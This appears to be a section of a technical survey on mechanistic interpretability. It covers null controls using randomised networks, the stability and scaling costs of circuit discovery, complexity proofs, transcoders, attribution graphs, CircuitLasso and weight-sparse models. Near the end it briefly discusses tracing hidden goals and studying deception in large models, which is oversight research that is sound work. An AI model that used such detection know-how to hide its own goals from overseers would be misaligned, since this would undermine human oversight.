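In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to seem responsive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check. In its example, a probe trained on the activations of an untrained BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper also cites studies that found plausible circuits and causal abstractions in random networks, such as the nonlinear alignment maps for IOI in untrained Pythia models.

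The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare their scores with the real network's. With B copies, the p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1). With 20 copies, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none scores at least as well and 2/21 (0.095) if one does.

Randomising all of the model's weights tests whether the finding depends on training at all. Randomising one block of layers tests whether it depends on what that block learned. Repeating the analysis on a partially trained copy shows whether the finding appears before the model can do the task.

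The paper demonstrates this test on probes, not on circuits, and describes it as a low bar. A parasite feature would probably pass, because it relies on directions that the model learned in training. If two rival circuits both outperform the random copies, the test can't show which one is responsible. To distinguish them, the paper recommends richer interventions, for which the two circuits would lead to different results. It notes that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always work, since two explanations can be equally simple.

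### Controls to run before trusting a circuit

None of these studies recommends every control below, but the controls are compatible and most require no new training.

- **Score only the selected edges.** Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also hid the differences between their circuits.
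- **Vary the replacement signals.** Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the discovery with weaker and stronger interventions. When they added noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most variable at an intermediate noise level of about 0.2, so a single level would have given a misleading picture.
- **Repeat the discovery.** They propose at least 100 bootstrap samples, with an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.
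- **Test on other prompts and other tasks.** A circuit should work on variants of its task that the experimenter believes use the same mechanism. Ablating it should also hurt that task more than it hurts unrelated tasks, and more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers does.
- **Include a case with a known answer.** InterpBench offers models in which a method should find a particular circuit, and randomised networks offer models in which it should find none. The randomised version can be cheap. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at one layer takes a single forward pass or less.
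- **Report the alternatives.** If several circuits pass, the result is the whole set, along with any edges they share and any predictions on which they differ.

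## What makes both methods hard to scale

Repeating a circuit search 100 times to check its stability is feasible in GPT-2 small, but few groups could afford it in CodeLlama 13B, where one search took 32 GPUs. Broader behaviours are also hard to study because researchers can seldom write prompts that isolate them. Once the computation finishes, someone still has to work out what the result means.

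### Counting the subspaces to train

Each run of DAS tests one variable of a hypothesis at one layer and token position, and it needs pairs of inputs for which the hypothesis predicts the output. For example, if a model has 32 layers, the prompts have 10 positions worth testing, and the hypothesis has 5 variables, a full search takes 32 × 10 × 5 = 1,600 training runs. Trying four subspace sizes raises this to 6,400.

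The subspace is small, since sixteen directions in an activation with 4,096 coordinates amount to 65,536 numbers. Most of the computation goes into running the language model on every pair and computing gradients from the output back to the patched layer. Each run therefore takes more compute on a larger model, and a model with more layers also needs more runs.

Some methods shorten the search. Boundless DAS learns the subspace's size, and HyperDAS selects the token. Patching whole states first, as Li and colleagues did, narrows the set of sites without training. But it can miss a site where two pieces of information have opposite effects, because the effects may cancel out.

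However, more computation doesn't remove the need for a hypothesis. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that hypothesis-driven methods in general require the experimenter to know in advance what to look for.

### Counting the edges

Circuit discovery can start without a hypothesis about variables, but the number of possible connections grows quickly. In a model with L layers of H heads, where each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, the number of edges is roughly

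1.5 × (L × H)²

because each head can receive information from about half of the others, on average, through three inputs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives about 31,000 edges, close to the exact count of 32,491. CodeLlama 13B has 40 layers of 40 heads. That is 11 times as many heads, but about 120 times as many edges.

If each run took a tenth of a second, patching every edge for one pair of prompts would take 54 minutes in GPT-2 small and four and a half days in CodeLlama. Gradient methods estimate all the effects in only a few passes, so the number of edges matters less for them.

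Using features as nodes makes the graph far larger. With 65,536 features per layer, there are 4.3 billion possible pairs between any two layers. Yin and colleagues point out that training a mask would require one parameter for each pair. Attribution graphs are feasible because only a small share of the features is active on any one prompt.

The number of SAEs also grows with the number of layers. Marks and colleagues trained three per layer, which would mean 240 in a model with 80 layers. An experimenter could instead put SAEs on the residual stream at only a few layers. Everything the later layers use still passes through those states, but the circuit no longer shows how the model computed that information in the layers between them.

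### What the complexity results prove

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies whether an algorithm can avoid most of this search. In its version of the patching problem, we are given a network, one source input, several base inputs and a number k. The task is to find at most k neurons such that patching them from the source input produces the source's output on every base input.

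We can easily check a proposed set of neurons by running the network, but finding one is hard because there are so many possible sets. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem remains hard even when restricted to shallow networks and small circuits, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

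Finding a set of neurons that produces the source's output is easy if we only need to know one member whose removal would break it. We can patch neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output is right on every base input. The last neuron added is the one we need, though all the others may be superfluous. This search takes at most one test per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They argue that ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones.

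These are worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as units. They bear on transformers, which contain such networks, but trained models could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, though they don't prove it. The problems they study also require the circuit to match the network's output exactly, whereas researchers often accept 85% faithfulness. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether tolerating errors would make the problem easier. When the circuit only has to work on a known list of inputs, the problem can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that has good solvers.

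They also suggest that this hardness explains why discovery methods give inconsistent results. It may contribute, but noisy edge scores and different replacement values would cause inconsistency even if the search were easy. The proofs give good reason to distrust any claim that a circuit is the smallest possible, but they don't show that useful circuits can't be found.

### The cost of a cross-layer transcoder

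Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because each layer's features need a separate decoder matrix for every layer they write to. A model with 16 layers needs 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoders, compared with 16 for ordinary transcoders. A model with 80 layers needs 3,240.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training these transcoders. Its main example is Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 coordinates. With 65,536 features per layer, each decoder has 134 million parameters, so all 136 decoders have about 18 billion, roughly 15 times as many as the language model itself.

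The library divides the features among several GPUs so that no GPU has to hold all the decoders. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Storing the language model's activations for these tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes. Rounding them to 8 bits and compressing them reduced this to around 4 terabytes, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

In this model and in GPT-2, the transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance they were trained to reproduce, and the rest ends up in error nodes. Draye and colleagues tried to train directly for a better replacement model, but the results were unstable.

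### How large the models have been

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used ordinary transcoders in five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They describe this as the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date. They tested only the answers of a 32-billion-parameter version because they had no transcoders for models above 14 billion.

Once the transcoders existed, tracing a graph took seconds in the smallest model and a minute or two in the largest. Memory was a tighter limit than time. Hanna and Ameisen kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory and the remaining features were unlikely to matter. Even 7,500 features can have up to 28 million connections. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 terabytes of disk space for repeating the study.

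Published examples of each method include models of these sizes:

| Method | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained subspaces (DAS) | Qwen 2.5 72B | Labelling sentences as literal or metaphoric |
| Masks over edges between components | CodeLlama 13B | Evaluating Boolean expressions |
| Neuron circuits | Llama 3.1 8B | Verb agreement, state capitals |
| Feature graphs, open model | Qwen 3 14B | Choosing articles and verbs, rhyming |
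| Feature graphs, closed model | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | Selected single prompts |

AI companies may have applied the methods to larger models without publishing the results. The number of parameters is only one limit. Lieberum and colleagues had already analysed how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions in 2023. The subspace study in the table used a larger model than the circuit studies did, but it trained subspaces at one site and did not trace connections.

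### The same task at different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know whether a model represents a word before writing it and chooses the preceding words to fit. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the next word will be "accountant".

The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always produced "a". Accuracy on nouns that need "an" rose with model size and exceeded 80% in the 14-billion-parameter model. That model's graphs contained features for the planned noun, which activated features that promote the right article.

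The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had such features too, but far fewer were active when the models answered wrongly. Multiplying these features' activations by five made "an" much more likely on prompts the models had got wrong, and setting them to zero made it less likely on prompts the models had got right. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

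Longer plans were rarer. When the models completed rhyming couplets, the largest rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, its graphs showed features for the rhyming sound, which the model retrieved near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and amplified those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original lines did. So the models aimed for a rhyme without clearly preparing for it, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found such preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

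A circuit from a small model can therefore lack a step that a larger model performs. This weakens the case for studying small models as substitutes for larger ones but doesn't rule out doing so. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for two-step questions such as the Dallas one look similar in Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Behaviours without a matched prompt

Matched prompts are easy to write for short tasks such as IOI, where changing one word changes the answer and leaves every other token in the same position.

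Two long reasoning traces seldom line up token by token. Suppose a model solves a word problem in 500 tokens. Changing one number in the problem may change the wording and length of many later steps, so token 200 in one solution no longer corresponds to token 200 in the other. If the experimenter instead patches an early step of the same solution, the model may write different text from then on, and every later state then depends on that text as well as on the patch.

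Zhu and colleagues partly avoided this in their study of thinking mode by running both models on the same tokens. But they scored only the final answers, so their results don't show which steps of the reasoning the subspace affected.

Open-ended text has no final answer to score. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a particular word while they continued a children's story. A program could check whether the word appeared, but to judge whether the story remained coherent, they used another language model and checked some of its judgments by hand. They also had to read outputs to decide whether the text before the word had changed to fit it.

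An attribution graph doesn't need a matched prompt, but it has to start from a particular output. For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the line it had already written and traced backwards from the rhyming word. A hidden goal that influences a whole conversation may have no single word to trace from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in activation space, such as one that represents refusing a request. Someone would first have to find that direction with a probe or a difference of class means, and if it represented something else, the graph would show what caused that instead.

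### Grouping a graph automatically

Pruned graphs can still be too large to read. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that these graphs typically have 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B. They cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one graph. At that rate, 100 prompts would take five working weeks.

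Their method groups the features by how they respond to other prompts:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, with similar sentence structure.
2. The method records where each feature is most active on each new prompt.
3. Fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles. It may detect a particular word, detect a family of related words, respond to a relationship, or promote an upcoming word.
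4. Features with the same role and name form a group.

The new prompts help because a single prompt can leave a feature's role ambiguous. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on the final "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labelled it "say capital".

The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the method placed 458 of them in eight groups. A published manual version used 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for the manual ones, but a group with dozens of members is harder to check by hand.

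To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to make prompts about the other 49 states produce "Austin" by suppressing the groups for the original state and amplifying the groups for Texas. This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic Texas groups and 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked, and choosing the most influential features worked for at most six states. Both conditions used automatic groups for the original state because human versions didn't exist, so the result compares automatic and human labelling only for the Texas groups.

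The method did less well on some other subjects, although nobody had adjusted it for them:

| Question | Swaps that worked | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates count a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the method adjusted the strength when the default failed. The default multiplied activations by 20, far beyond their normal range. The random features had the same advantages, so the labels do contain useful information. But such strong interventions don't show that the groups have the same roles when their activations are left unchanged.

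### Regression in place of interventions

Yin and colleagues propose CircuitLasso, which finds connections without patching or gradients. It runs the model on many ordinary inputs, records the activations, and tries to predict each feature from the features in an earlier layer. If Z₁ holds the activations of the earlier features and Z₂ those of the later ones, it looks for a matrix of coefficients A that minimises

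‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A)

As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges. The method doesn't require matched prompts, so it could work for broader behaviours.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 InterpBench models with known circuits and on an IOI task. They measured errors as the number of edges one would have to add or remove to correct each circuit. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors in 16 seconds, compared with 2.98 errors in 49 seconds for EAP-IG and 3.61 in 34 seconds for EAP. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges.

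CircuitLasso is fast, but its edges are not causal evidence. It can draw an edge between two features because they occur in the same sentences, even if neither affects the other. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation from the text and warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects. Patching the proposed edges afterwards would be a sensible check.

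Yin and colleagues' test on their largest model, Gemma 2 9B, also gives weaker evidence of scaling than the model's size suggests. They used CircuitLasso to remove gender information from a classifier of professions, as Marks and colleagues had done in Pythia-70M. It selected the features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for the earlier method. But CircuitLasso used features from a single layer and didn't trace a circuit through the model. Yin and colleagues traced a full feature circuit only in GPT-2 small. After retraining, the classifier was 96.9% accurate on balanced data, but a simple probe that used a few SAE latents reached 95.0%, so this task hardly needs a circuit.

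### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

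They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

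Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. So a circuit from a sparse model can suggest how an ordinary one might fail.

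Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. The three circuits they chose because they seemed simple still took about a day of work each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

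To study an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the existing model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and both tests used a model with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest applying the method to a narrow but important behaviour of a large model, such as deception or refusal, so that the sparse model wouldn't have to reproduce everything the large model can do.
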